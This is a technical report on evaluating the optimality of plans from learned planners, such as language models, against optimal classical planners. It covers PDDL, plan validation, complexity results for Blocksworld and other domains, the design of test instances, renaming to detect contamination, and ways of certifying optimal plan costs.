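# Measuring how far learned planners fall short of optimal plans

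## Plans, optimal solvers and learned planners

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted moves, and works out which moves to make and in what order. The field goes back to the 1960s and to Shakey, an early mobile robot whose builders needed a way to write such problems down and an algorithm to solve them. Most planners since then have worked by search, and some can prove that no better plan exists than the one they return. A newer kind of planner is a neural network, often a large language model (a model trained on huge amounts of text to continue it), that reads the problem and writes out a plan directly. Researchers can measure how far its plans fall short of the best possible ones, but the measurement is easy to get wrong.

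### The planning task

Classical planning is the plainest version of the problem: the planner knows the starting state completely, and every action has exactly one outcome. Helmert and Domshlak (2009), in *Landmarks, Critical Paths and Abstractions*, define a task by four things: a set V of facts that can be true or false, a set O of actions, an initial state I and a goal G. A state is just the set of facts that hold at that moment. Each action o has preconditions pre(o), which must all hold before the action is legal, add effects add(o), which become true, delete effects del(o), which stop being true, and a cost of zero or more. Taking o in state s leads to the state

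(s \ del(o)) ∪ add(o).

A valid plan is a sequence of actions, each legal in the state where it is applied, that ends in a state where every fact in G holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. The optimal cost, C*, is the lowest cost of any valid plan. If every action costs 1, a plan's cost equals its length.

The standard toy example is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, or unstack it from one. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) give their model one small solved example before each test problem. In that example, block b1 starts on b4, b4 is on b2, and b2 and b3 are on the table. The goal is to have b2 on b1 and b4 on b3.

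Unstacking b1 from b4 is legal at the start because b1 is on b4, nothing is on b1 and the hand is empty. The action deletes those three facts and adds the facts that the hand holds b1 and that b4 is clear. Here are two complete plans.

| Step | Shortest plan | Table-first plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack b1 from b4 | unstack b1 from b4 |
| 2 | put down b1 | put down b1 |
| 3 | unstack b4 from b2 | unstack b4 from b2 |
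| 4 | stack b4 on b3 | put down b4 |
| 5 | pick up b2 | pick up b4 |
| 6 | stack b2 on b1 | stack b4 on b3 |
| 7 | | pick up b2 |
| 8 | | stack b2 on b1 |

The longer plan puts every block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up, a method that always works in Blocksworld. Here it wastes two actions by putting b4 on the table and immediately picking it up again.

Any plan needs at least six actions, because three blocks must each move at least once and every move takes two actions, a lift and a release. Block b2 must leave the table to get onto b1, b4 must leave b2 to get onto b3, and b1 must move because it is sitting on b4 and the hand can lift only a clear block. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, prove more generally that with m blocks, q of which already stand where the goal allows, every plan needs at least m − q moves. Here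 m is 4 and q is 1, since only b3 can stay put, so the bound is again three moves.

### Writing tasks down and checking plans

Planners read tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). It was created in 1998 to give a new competition between planning programs a single notation, and Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call it the de facto standard. A PDDL task consists of two files. The domain file defines the kinds of facts and the actions, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. One Blocksworld domain file therefore works for any number of instances, whether they have four blocks or four hundred. Its actions are templates, such as "unstack x from y", and the planner replaces x and y with specific blocks.

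VAL checks whether a plan is valid for a given pair of domain and problem files. It runs through the actions in order, tests each one's preconditions in the state where it occurs, and tests the goal at the end. Howey and Long (2003) describe it in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*. They could build it because the third International Planning Competition had settled on a precise meaning for the language, and therefore on what counts as a valid plan.

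VAL accepts both plans in the table because validity doesn't depend on length. Checking that a plan is *optimal* is much harder. A validator needs only one pass through the actions, which takes time polynomial in the size of the input. Certifying optimality requires showing that no better plan exists, which Katz and colleagues point out is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. An evaluator can therefore quickly confirm that a learned planner's plan is valid without knowing whether it is optimal.

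### Optimal, satisficing and agile planners

Planning researchers distinguish three problems that use the same input files. In optimal planning, the goal is to find a plan of cost C*. In satisficing planning, any valid plan is acceptable, but lower-cost plans are better. In agile planning, the goal is to find a valid plan as fast as possible, regardless of its cost. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) lists one track for each.

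The International Planning Competition scores optimal, satisficing and agile planners differently. In its 2023 numeric track, which copied the classical setting, optimal planners had 30 minutes and were scored on the number of tasks they solved. Satisficing planners also had 30 minutes, and their score was the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of their own best plan. Agile planners had five minutes and scored 1 if they answered within a second, or 1 − log(T)/log(300) if they took T seconds. On the small Blocksworld instance, with the six-action plan as the reference, a planner that finds that plan after twenty minutes scores 1 as an optimal planner, 1 as a satisficing planner and 0 as an agile one. A planner that finds the eight-action plan in half a second scores 1 as an agile planner and 0.75 as a satisficing one, but that plan would disqualify it from the optimal track.

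Most optimal planners use some form of A* search, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968. A* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored. For each state s, it adds g(s), the lowest cost found so far of reaching s, to h(s), an estimate of the remaining cost, and it explores the state with the smallest sum next. The estimate h is a *heuristic*, and it is *admissible* if it never overestimates. If h is admissible, the first goal state that A* takes off the list has the optimal cost C*. Until then, the list contains some state on an optimal plan, reached at the lowest possible cost, and the sum for that state is at most C* because h never overestimates the remaining cost. A goal state reached by a higher-cost route has a sum above C*, so A* explores the state on the optimal plan before it.

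An h that is zero everywhere is also admissible, but with it A* has to expand nearly every state it can reach at a cost below C*. A good heuristic gives estimates that are high but never exceed the true remaining cost. The landmark-cut heuristic (LM-cut) of Helmert and Domshlak looks for *landmarks*, which are sets of actions of which every plan must use at least one. It adds up the cost of the cheapest action in each set, while ensuring that no action contributes more than its own cost in total. To find landmarks quickly, it works on a simplified task whose actions have no delete effects. In the simplified version of the small instance, the hand still counts as empty after it has lifted b1, so b1 never needs to be put down and five actions are enough. LM-cut's estimate for the starting state can therefore be at most 5, while the true cost is 6.

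The estimate falls further short of the optimum on bigger instances. For one nine-block instance, Helmert and Domshlak report an estimate of 16 against an optimum of 30, and A* explored 13,162 states in about 14 seconds to prove that optimum. Another nine-block instance required only 347 states, while a ten-block one required 239,854 states and more than five minutes.

LAMA is the satisficing planner that most studies of learned planners use for comparison. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a program that first runs a greedy search, which expands whichever state looks closest to the goal and ignores the cost of reaching that state. Once it has a plan, it starts again from the initial state with weighted A*, which ranks states by g + w·h. A large weight w favours speed and a small one favours cheap plans, and LAMA lowers w from one round to the next until it has exhausted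 the search space or someone stops it. Its two heuristics (one counts landmark facts still to be achieved, the other is a variant of an older estimate called FF) can both overestimate, so a LAMA plan normally comes with no proof that it is the cheapest. LAMA won the satisficing track in 2008. The length of its plans depends on how long it runs, so whether another planner beats LAMA on quality can depend on how much time LAMA was given.

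### Why any plan can be easy and the shortest one hard

The table-first rule solves every solvable Blocksworld instance. Gupta and Nau show that it takes time proportional to the size of the problem and uses at most 2m moves. They also give a slightly better polynomial-time method that moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can. This method needs at most 2(m − q) moves, and every plan needs at least m − q, so its plans are never more than twice as long as the best ones. Any ratio that a study reports for Blocksworld should be compared with that factor of two, which takes very little computation to achieve.

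Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists unless P equals NP. The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose a is on c and d is on e, and the goal is to have a on e and d on c. Block a cannot move to e until d leaves, and d cannot move to c until a leaves. One of them has to move to the table first, so the instance takes three moves instead of two. With a single deadlock, moving either block to the table gives the same plan length. When many deadlocks overlap, moving one well-chosen block to the table can break several at once, and finding the smallest set of blocks that breaks them all is as hard as a known NP-complete problem about removing cycles from a graph. The earlier four-block instance has no deadlock, so its shortest plan matches the lower bound of three moves.

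This asymmetry is specific to Blocksworld and similar domains. In Sokoban, the warehouse puzzle of pushing boxes onto marked squares, finding any plan is PSPACE-complete. A general-purpose planner also doesn't automatically benefit from an easy domain, because it isn't given the table-first rule. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), LAMA solved 28 of 45 large Blocksworld instances with 30 minutes for each. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 11 of 90 comparable instances with a limit of 300 seconds.

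A learned planner and an optimal one are hard to compare because the optimal planner has to find a shortest plan, which in Blocksworld is much harder than finding any valid plan. A learned planner that has picked up the table-first rule will solve instances on which the optimal planner runs out of time, so it will rank higher on the number of instances solved. Comparing plan lengths on the instances that both solved will favor the optimal planner, but that sample leaves out the instances on which the optimal planner ran out of time.

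### What a learned planner is

In this report, a learned planner is a trained model that outputs a plan directly, without a search procedure that guarantees the result. Some are trained specifically for planning, such as PlanGPT, a language model that *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (2026) compares with the planner Fast Downward in an optimal configuration. Others are general-purpose models. Corrêa and colleagues gave such models the two PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, and asked for a plan. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245 of 360 instances across eight domains, while the strongest classical planner in the study solved 234.

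LeanPlan is not a learned planner under this definition, although it relies on a language model. The model writes a heuristic and a machine-checked proof that the heuristic is admissible, and an ordinary A* search then uses the heuristic to find an optimal plan.

A learned planner in the strict sense guarantees neither a valid plan nor an optimal one. Its first action might be to unstack b4 from b2 while b1 is still on top, which is illegal. It might return no plan, or only part of one. It might also return the eight-action plan, and Corrêa and colleagues often saw the table-first strategy in the models' Blocksworld reasoning. Pairing the model with VAL filters out illegal plans, because any plan that VAL rejects counts as no answer. No comparable check exists for optimality, since VAL can count the actions in the eight-action plan but can't determine that a six-action plan exists. An optimal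 planner that fails typically reports that it ran out of time or memory, whereas a learned planner returns its bad plans in the same form as its good ones.

Katz and colleagues consider it "meaningless to measure" how often a planner without an optimality guarantee happens to find an optimal plan. They have a point, because a planner that finds optimal plans for a hundred instances could still miss the optimum on the next, so no success rate can guarantee optimality. Still, anyone whose plans use fuel or robot time wants to know how much more a planner uses than necessary, and the satisficing score that Katz and colleagues describe measures this. An optimality rate is therefore best read as describing a planner only on the particular instances tested.

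### Three quantities

*Coverage* is the share of instances for which the planner returns a valid plan within its time, memory or token limit. The *optimality rate* is the share of all attempted instances for which the planner returns a valid plan with cost C*. When every action has cost 1, the *gap* for a valid plan of length L is L − C*, the number of excess actions. The gap is undefined for a failed attempt. On the small instance, the gap is 0 for the six-action plan and 2 for the eight-action plan.

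Suppose a planner attempts ten instances and returns seven valid plans, four of which are as short as possible. Its coverage is 70% and its optimality rate is 40%. Its average gap is taken over the seven valid plans, four of which have a gap of zero, so it excludes the three failures. Measuring coverage requires only the plan validator VAL. The optimality rate and average gap require the optimal value C* for each instance, which the planner under test cannot supply.

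## Choosing domains and test instances

In Blocksworld, the table-first rule can have an optimality rate of 100% or 0%, depending on the test instances. Suppose twelve blocks stand in six towers of two, and the goal is to turn every tower upside down. Every block has to move, which takes at least 24 actions, and the rule uses exactly 24. Now suppose the blocks form four towers of two and four single blocks, and the goal is to move the top block of each tower onto a different single block. Eight actions are enough, but the rule uses 16 because it puts each top block on the table first. A test set with only the first kind of instance would therefore make the rule look optimal, even though its plans are twice as long as necessary on the second kind.

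### Why one domain is not enough

Shortest plans are easy to find in some domains and practically infeasible to find in others, so an optimality rate that is trivial in one domain can be impressive in another. Helmert (2006), in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice*, classified the domains of the first four International Planning Competitions by how hard it is to find a shortest or nearly shortest plan. The proof for Airport is in Helmert's *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (2006). The classifications below cover five of the domains and assume that P is not equal to NP.

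| Domain | Task | Finding any plan | Finding a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | Carry balls between two rooms | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Blocksworld | Rebuild towers of blocks | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Satellite | Point instruments and take images | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| FreeCell | Play a solitaire card game | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Airport | Move aircraft along taxiways | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

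The Gripper robot has two arms. With an even number n of balls, its shortest plan has 3n − 1 actions: n pick-ups, n drops, n/2 trips across and n/2 − 1 trips back. A learned planner that always carries two balls at a time will be optimal on every instance, however large, so a perfect score in Gripper is evidence of little more than that simple habit.

In Satellite, as in Blocksworld, simple methods produce plans within a constant factor of the optimum, but no polynomial-time method gets arbitrarily close, so cost ratios there need the same caution. Helmert shows that in delivery domains where vehicles can hold several packages but not an unlimited number, no polynomial-time method stays within any constant factor of the optimum, under widely held assumptions about NP. The gap for any fast planner can therefore grow with the size of the instance. Some Airport tasks have shortest plans with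 exponentially many actions, too many for any planner to write out in reasonable time.

The organisers of the 2004 competition looked for this kind of spread. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) describes their domains, which range from ones where a plan is easy to find to PSPACE-complete ones.

The mix of domains also affects which planner comes out ahead. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the strongest classical planner, but without the Childsnack domain it would have lost, 201 instances to 211.

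The number of instances per domain also acts as a hidden weight. In a 2019 paper for the ICAPS Workshop on the International Planning Competition, Moraru and Edelkamp ran five optimal planners on 2,071 instances from 69 domains. Some domains had 5 instances and one had 202. Scorpion solved the most instances, 1,208 against 1,164 for Complementary2. When Moraru and Edelkamp averaged the share solved in each domain instead, Complementary2 led by 62.08% to 60.11%. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to use the same number of instances in every domain, as Corrêa and colleagues did.

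### Generating instances

A generator is a program that writes a PDDL problem file from a random seed and parameters such as the number of blocks. Katz and colleagues recommend fresh instances from generators over scraped collections. Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the Learning Track of the 2023 competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, using the parameter distributions of the competition's test set. The tasks ranged from 5 to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, 1 to 78 boxes in Sokoban, and 1 to 470 passengers in Miconic, a domain about running an elevator.

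Random generation doesn't make a test neutral. Helmert describes a study in which Bylander drew planning tasks at random from a very general model. A trivial procedure settled the vast majority of them. It reports failure if there is a goal that no action achieves, and otherwise keeps taking any action that raises the number of satisfied goals. Rintanen later tested planners on the hard region of a similar model, where a planner based on logical satisfiability vastly outperformed the heuristic planners FF and LPG. On the standard benchmark domains, FF usually beats that kind of planner by a huge margin. Helmert takes this as a sign that random tasks don't resemble typical applications very well, although he also warns against testing a planner on the benchmarks that inspired its design.

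The report needs to include the generator's parameters, version and seed, along with any rule for throwing instances away. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe their mazes this way in *Beyond A\**. They turned 30–50% of the cells into walls, picked a random start and goal, and kept the maze only if its shortest path was at least as long as the maze was wide or high. A reader can rebuild that distribution and see that the rule removes mazes in which the goal is a few steps from the start.

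### Spreading instances over optimal length

The number of objects can be a poor guide to difficulty, although it is convenient because the generator takes it as an input. The two twelve-block families above have optimal lengths of 24 and 8. The same problem appears in competition instances. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2007) lists optimal lengths for a range of them. A six-block and an eight-block Blocksworld instance both need 20 actions, while a seven-block one needs 22. In Logistics, a package-delivery domain, instances 7-1 and 8-1 both need 44 actions, while the later instance 9-0 needs only 36.

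General structural variety isn't a good substitute either. Cenamor and Pozanco, in the same ICAPS proceedings, computed up to 114 features for each instance of the 2018 competition, such as the number of objects and the values of several heuristics. On these features, the instances of the Spider domain differed from one another by 12.5 on average and those of Data-network by 0.9. The spread of planners' successes and failures was about the same in both domains, with standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.49, although Cenamor and Pozanco had expected planners to solve nearly all or nearly none of a set of similar instances.

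A better method is to generate far more instances than the test needs, find C* for each, sort them into bands by optimal length and draw the same number from each band. In Blocksworld, bands must be at least two actions wide, because every move is a lift and a release, and so a plan that begins and ends with an empty hand has an even number of actions. The optimality rate should then be reported for each band, because if most of the instances are short, a single average can hide a planner's failure on every instance whose optimal plan is longer than 20 actions.

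The bands have to be based on C*, not on the length of whatever plan a planner returned. Corrêa and colleagues mention a valid 1,729-step Miconic plan by GPT-5. LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks, and its longest plan had 1,438 steps. GPT-5's plan was therefore at least 291 steps longer than LAMA's plan for the same task, and at least that much longer than an optimal plan.

Optimal plan length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Helmert and Röger calculated how many states A* must explore if its heuristic falls one action short of the true remaining cost. Logistics instances 7-1 and 8-1 both have an optimal length of 44, but the first requires at least 17,617 states and the second at least 4,843. A Gripper instance with an optimal length of 47 requires more than five million. Grouping instances by optimal length is still useful within a domain, but a 40-action Gripper plan and a 40-action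 Logistics plan are not equally hard to find.

Very short instances also make the cost ratio coarse. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2023), a widely used planning benchmark for language models, gives an example in which GPT-4 takes six actions where four would do. The two extra actions, an unnecessary lift and release, give a ratio of 1.5, but they would give only 1.05 if the optimal plan had 40 actions. According to Corrêa and colleagues, PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps, whereas some plans in their own Blocksworld set have more than 1,000 steps.

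### Contamination and renaming

Valmeekam and colleagues put all of PlanBench on GitHub, including about 26,250 prompts and the scripts that produce them. This makes their results easy to reproduce, but the instances, and plans for them, may be in the training data of later models. This is a serious problem for a study of optimality, because a model that has seen an instance together with a shortest plan can return that plan from memory, and the evaluator will record a gap of zero.

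Generating fresh test instances works well for avoiding overlap with the training data if the instances are large, but small ones quickly run out. Five blocks can stand on a table in only 501 different arrangements. If each goal specifies a complete arrangement, that gives 251,001 pairs of start and goal, and only 2,111 if the names of the blocks are ignored. A model that has trained on a few hundred thousand random five-block instances has probably seen nearly every test instance with the blocks renamed. Katz and colleagues warn that random splits of a dataset can put structurally identical instances in both the training and test sets. Comparing the text of the instances isn't enough to catch them. Lehnert and colleagues rejected duplicate tasks, but a Sokoban puzzle on a square grid can also have up to seven rotated or mirrored copies whose text differs. An evaluator can catch such copies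 by converting every instance to a standard form, with fixed rules for naming and orientation, before comparing them.

Another remedy is to replace the name of every action, fact and object in the task with a random string. "Unstack b1 from b4" might become "qzx7 w2k from p9d". Renaming doesn't affect classical planners, because they never use the meaning of a name. It also leaves the optimal cost C* unchanged, so the evaluator needs to find C* only once and can compare the gap on each instance before and after renaming. Corrêa and colleagues renamed all 360 of their tasks this way and counted the valid plans.

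| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Renaming didn't fully disguise the domains. The Gemini models expose their reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out the domain from the structure of the rules. It consistently did so in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Training on similar tasks may have helped it in the four domains it recognised. In the other four, it solved 134 tasks after renaming, down from 141, and Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recalling a known domain can't fully explain its ability. Its total also fell by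 seven in the recognised domains, from 104 to 97, so recognition didn't visibly reduce the loss.

Differences of a few tasks are hard to interpret because each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved four more Transport tasks after renaming. It also produced many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, so some failures may come from the token limit and not from losing the meaning of the words. The study counted valid plans of any length, so a model could keep its score after renaming while its plans became longer. An evaluator interested in optimality has to measure plan length separately.

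### Splitting training and test instances by size

The test set for a planner trained on solved instances also has to measure generalisation. A random split tests whether the planner can handle new instances of the kind it trained on. A split by size, with small instances for training and larger ones for testing, shows whether the planner has learned a method that still works as instances grow.

The same planner can look very different on short, familiar test instances than on longer or unfamiliar ones. Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2025), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, tested several ways of improving a large language model that writes out complete plans. Fine-tuning alone was not enough, especially on tasks unlike the training data. Prompting the model to reason step by step made more of its plans executable, meaning that every action was legal, but did much less to help them reach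 the goal. Reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on a score for its own output, improved both executability and goal-reaching, particularly on problems that needed longer plans. A test set with only short, familiar instances could hide much of the difference between these methods.

A useful design has at least two test sets, one with new instances of the training sizes and another with larger ones. If the optimality rate is 90% on the first and 20% on the second, the planner has learned something that doesn't scale. If both rates are low, it hasn't learned the domain even at the training sizes. The larger instances should have longer optimal plans than the training instances as well as more objects, since an eight-block Blocksworld instance can have the same optimal plan length as a six-block one.

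### When the solver picks the test set

Measuring a gap requires C*, and the easiest way to get C* for every test instance is to keep only the instances that an optimal planner solved. This biases the test set toward easy instances. For example, of the 90 large Blocksworld instances in the LeanPlan study, this would keep only the 11 that Scorpion solved, and Scorpion's coverage on the test set would be 100%.

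Lehnert and colleagues trained a transformer called Searchformer on records of A* searches, each followed by the optimal plan. Their Sokoban puzzles had 7 × 7 grids with two boxes, and they kept only puzzles that A* solved. Some records reached almost 100,000 tokens, too many for the memory of their graphics processors, so they dropped every sequence longer than 10,000 tokens.

The length of a record depends on how many states A* explored, so the cut removed the puzzles that took A* the most search. In the maze version, each entry takes five tokens and every explored cell gets two entries. Sokoban entries are longer because they describe the boxes as well as the worker, so 10,000 tokens leave room for fewer than a thousand explored states. Helmert and Domshlak's A* explored more than 200 times as many on a single ten-block Blocksworld instance. Searchformer found optimal plans for 93.7% of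 its 200 test puzzles, but these were small puzzles that A* could finish quickly. Lehnert and colleagues also matched the lengths of the test sequences to those in the training data, so the result isn't evidence about longer sequences.

Using a solver to select instances can also remove ones that are hard only for that solver. Helmert and Röger report that neither of two leading optimal planners could solve more than 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks, because A* has to consider a huge number of equally good orders for moving the balls. Selecting tasks with either planner would exclude at least 12 of them, even though the optimal plan length for n balls is known to be 3n − 1.

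It is safer to fix the parameters and the number of instances, and then generate them all, before running the optimal planner. Instances that it can't solve stay in the set with a label, and the report gives their number for each domain and size. Replacing them with new random instances until the planner succeeds would leave only instances it can solve, just as dropping them would. Drawing equal numbers from bands of known optimal length has the same effect, so the evaluator should also report how many generated instances couldn't be assigned to a band. Unsolved instances can still count towards coverage, and a longer run or a specialised solver may find the optimal cost for some of them.

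## Establishing the optimal cost of each instance

To establish an instance's optimal cost C*, an evaluator needs a valid plan with that cost and a proof that no valid plan costs less. VAL can check the plan. The proof can come from an optimal planner's search, a formula for the domain, or the way the evaluator built the instance.

### Running an optimal planner

An optimal planner works in any domain whose PDDL features it supports, and its completed search proves that the plan it returns is optimal. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ragnarok, a portfolio that combines several planning techniques, won the optimal track with 77 tasks solved, ahead of Scorpion 2023 with 74 and Odin with 73. Results varied widely between domains, as four of the entries show. "Blind" is the organisers' baseline that searches without a heuristic,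 and "LM-cut" is their baseline that uses the LM-cut heuristic.

| Domain | Ragnarok | CEGAR++ | Blind | LM-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | 8 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Labyrinth | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantum circuits | 13 | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Recharging Robots | 14 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Ricochet Robots | 17 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Rubik's Cube | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Slitherlink | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 77 | 65 | 50 | 34 |

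Blind search solved 16 more tasks than LM-cut. Half of that lead comes from Rubik's Cube, which planners can solve only if they support conditional effects (effects that occur only when some extra condition holds). Half of the competitors supported them poorly or not at all. An evaluator should therefore run several solvers with different techniques on each instance, since a completed proof from any one of them is enough.

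Two systems from 2026 use language models to improve planners while still guaranteeing optimal plans. LeanPlan, whose heuristics come with machine-checked proofs, solved 281 of 900 tasks from the 2023 Learning Track, while Scorpion solved 221. On 270 tasks from three new domains, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion 51. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a program that chooses *patterns*, which are small sets of facts. The planner solves the task as if only the facts in a pattern mattered. Every plan for the real task also works in this simplified task, so the simplified task's optimal cost is never higher than the real one's. A bad choice of patterns can therefore slow the search but can't make its answer wrong. This method matched or beat the best of five baselines in four of seven domains.

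Other learned additions give up the guarantee of optimality. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) describes Moose, which learns rules from training tasks that an optimal planner can use to shrink its search. With these rules, the planner solved 182.8 of 240 tasks on average, and the plans it returned were optimal. But because the rules are learned from a finite set of examples, they could rule out every optimal plan on a new task. The cost of a plan found this way is therefore only an upper bound on C*, and the evaluator still needs a separate lower bound.

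### When the solver is wrong

An optimal planner with a bug can return a valid plan that isn't the cheapest. Nothing in its output reveals the error, and VAL will accept the plan. Under the 2008 International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for the optimisation tracks, a planner that returned one non-optimal plan in a domain lost all its points for that domain, although the organisers promised to let teams fix the bug and rerun if time allowed. The organisers also planned to write specialised solvers for the individual domains, which would give them optimal costs to compare against. Fišer and Pommerening reported that some bugs remained in the 2023 entries after several rounds of test runs.

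These errors all make the recorded optimum too high, because no valid plan can cost less than C*. Gaps then come out too small, and a learned planner that returns a plan of the same cost is wrongly scored as optimal. If the learned planner finds a plan that costs less, its gap is negative, and a script that tests whether the cost *equals* the recorded optimum will mark the better plan as a failure. The script should raise an alarm whenever a valid plan from any source costs less than the recorded optimum.

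An error in a recorded optimum shows up only if some planner finds a cheaper plan, so it is worth confirming at least a sample of the optima with a second solver that shares as little code as possible with the first. Scorpion, for example, extends Fast Downward, so a mistake in the code that reads the PDDL files could affect both. LeanPlan is better protected against errors than most solvers, because the proof checker Lean has verified both its search and its heuristic, and the proofs are about the same code that runs.

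Even a perfect solver can give a misleading C* if the instance is faulty. LeanPlan's input checks found a Floortile training task that marked a tile as clear while a robot occupied it, so a second robot could move onto it. C* for that file is the optimal cost of a slightly different puzzle from the one its designers intended. A learned planner that followed the intended rules could return a longer plan and look suboptimal.

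### Computing the optimum from a formula

In some domains, or in restricted families of instances, a short argument gives C* without any search, as with the formula 3n − 1 for Gripper. In Slitherlink, according to Fišer and Pommerening, each puzzle has a single solution and its plans differ only in the order of the actions, so every valid plan is optimal. A planner's optimality rate there always equals its coverage.

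Bohnet and colleagues use a formula for Blocksworld instances that are far too big for an optimal planner. The goal names a few *target* blocks and the order in which they must form a tower. No two targets start in the same tower. If T is the set of targets and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b at the start, the optimal cost is

C* = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1),

where the sum runs over all targets b in T.

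The lower bound comes from counting the blocks that have to move. The hand can't lift a target, or put anything on it, while another block is on top. No tower contains two targets, so the blocks above a target are never the ones the goal places there, and they must all move. Every target except the lowest one in the goal tower must also move, since it has to end up on a block that it wasn't on before. These blocks are all different, and each needs at least one lift and one release, so the lower bound is two actions for each block above a target plus two for each of the |T| − 1 targets that must move.

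A plan with this cost always exists. It puts every covering block on the table and then stacks the targets from the bottom up, so each of these blocks moves once. The plan's cost equals the lower bound, so the formula is exact.

The smallest instance in the hardest test set has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks stand on b3 and three on b16, so the optimal cost is 2·7 + 2·3 + 2·1 = 22. A* with LM-cut did not solve this instance within the 60-second limit.

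Bohnet and colleagues also state the condition that the lowest target stands directly on the table. In this example the lowest target, b16, stands on b31, but the formula still holds because the goal only requires b3 to be on b16. If the goal also required b16 to be on the table, b16 would have to move too and the optimum would be 24. An evaluator should therefore rederive a formula for the exact goals in the test set before relying on it.

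Another of their test sets has the same problem. It contains instances with a single target, for which the formula gives 2·depth(b), an even number, but the optimal costs listed for the set are all odd, starting with 5, 21 and 69. The costs would be odd if the goal were to hold the target, because the plan would end with a lift and no release. The correct formula would then be 2·depth(b) + 1, and the general formula would give a cost one action lower than any plan can achieve.

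There is also a variant with two targets in each tower, where the original formula would count some blocks twice. The replacement is Σ 2·D + 2N, where N is the number of towers and D is the number of blocks above the deeper target in each. This assumes that the upper target of each tower can go straight to its final place while the planner is clearing the tower, which is possible only if the upper targets belong at the bottom of the goal tower. In the opposite order, each of them would have to wait on the table first, and the true optimum would be higher than the formula. The text describes the order as "deep goals from all towers first", which is easy to misread. With 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 towers, LAMA's plans are exactly as long as the formula predicts, so the formula isn't too low for those instances. Running an ordinary planner on the smallest instances takes little compute and can catch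 this kind of mistake.

The conditions that make the formula work also make the instances easier. With one target per tower there are no deadlocks, so a planner that clears each target and then stacks them is optimal on instances of any size. A high optimality rate on this family is good evidence that the planner can trace long towers and keep track of hundreds of actions, but it is weak evidence of how the planner would do on instances where it has to choose which block to move out of the way.

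### Building instances with a certificate

Sliding puzzles have no simple formula for C*, but one can generate boards whose optimum is known in advance. Cheng and Ling (2026) do this in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, using 4 × 4 boards with numbered tiles, one blank and up to three blocked cells. A move slides one tile into the blank.

For any board s, let h(s) be the sum of each numbered tile's shortest distance to its goal cell, going around blocked cells. A move shifts one tile by one cell, so it can reduce h by at most 1. Since h is 0 on the solved board, any solution of s takes at least h(s) moves.

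The generator starts at the solved board, where h = 0, and makes d random moves, choosing only moves that raise h by exactly 1. The resulting board has h = d. Because h is a lower bound on the number of moves to a solution, the board needs at least d moves, and reversing the generator's moves solves it in exactly d. The optimal cost C* is therefore d. Anyone can check this without trusting a solver, by replaying the solution and adding up the distances that make up h.

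An example in one corner of the board shows what the rule on h does. The blank starts in the bottom right corner and circles through the four cells there, which hold three tiles. Each of the first six moves raises h by 1. The seventh would bring a tile closer to its goal cell and lower h from 6 to 5, so the generator rejects it. Twelve moves in the same direction return all three tiles to their goal cells, so the position after seven moves can be solved in five more, and a certificate of 7 would be false.

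Cheng and Ling used this method to make 320 boards, 20 for each combination of optimal length (10, 20, 30 or 40) and number of blocked cells (0 to 3), and another 80 with optimal lengths of 50 and 60. The evaluator can choose C* in advance, which makes it easy to spread instances evenly over optimal length, and no solver's time limit affects which boards are included.

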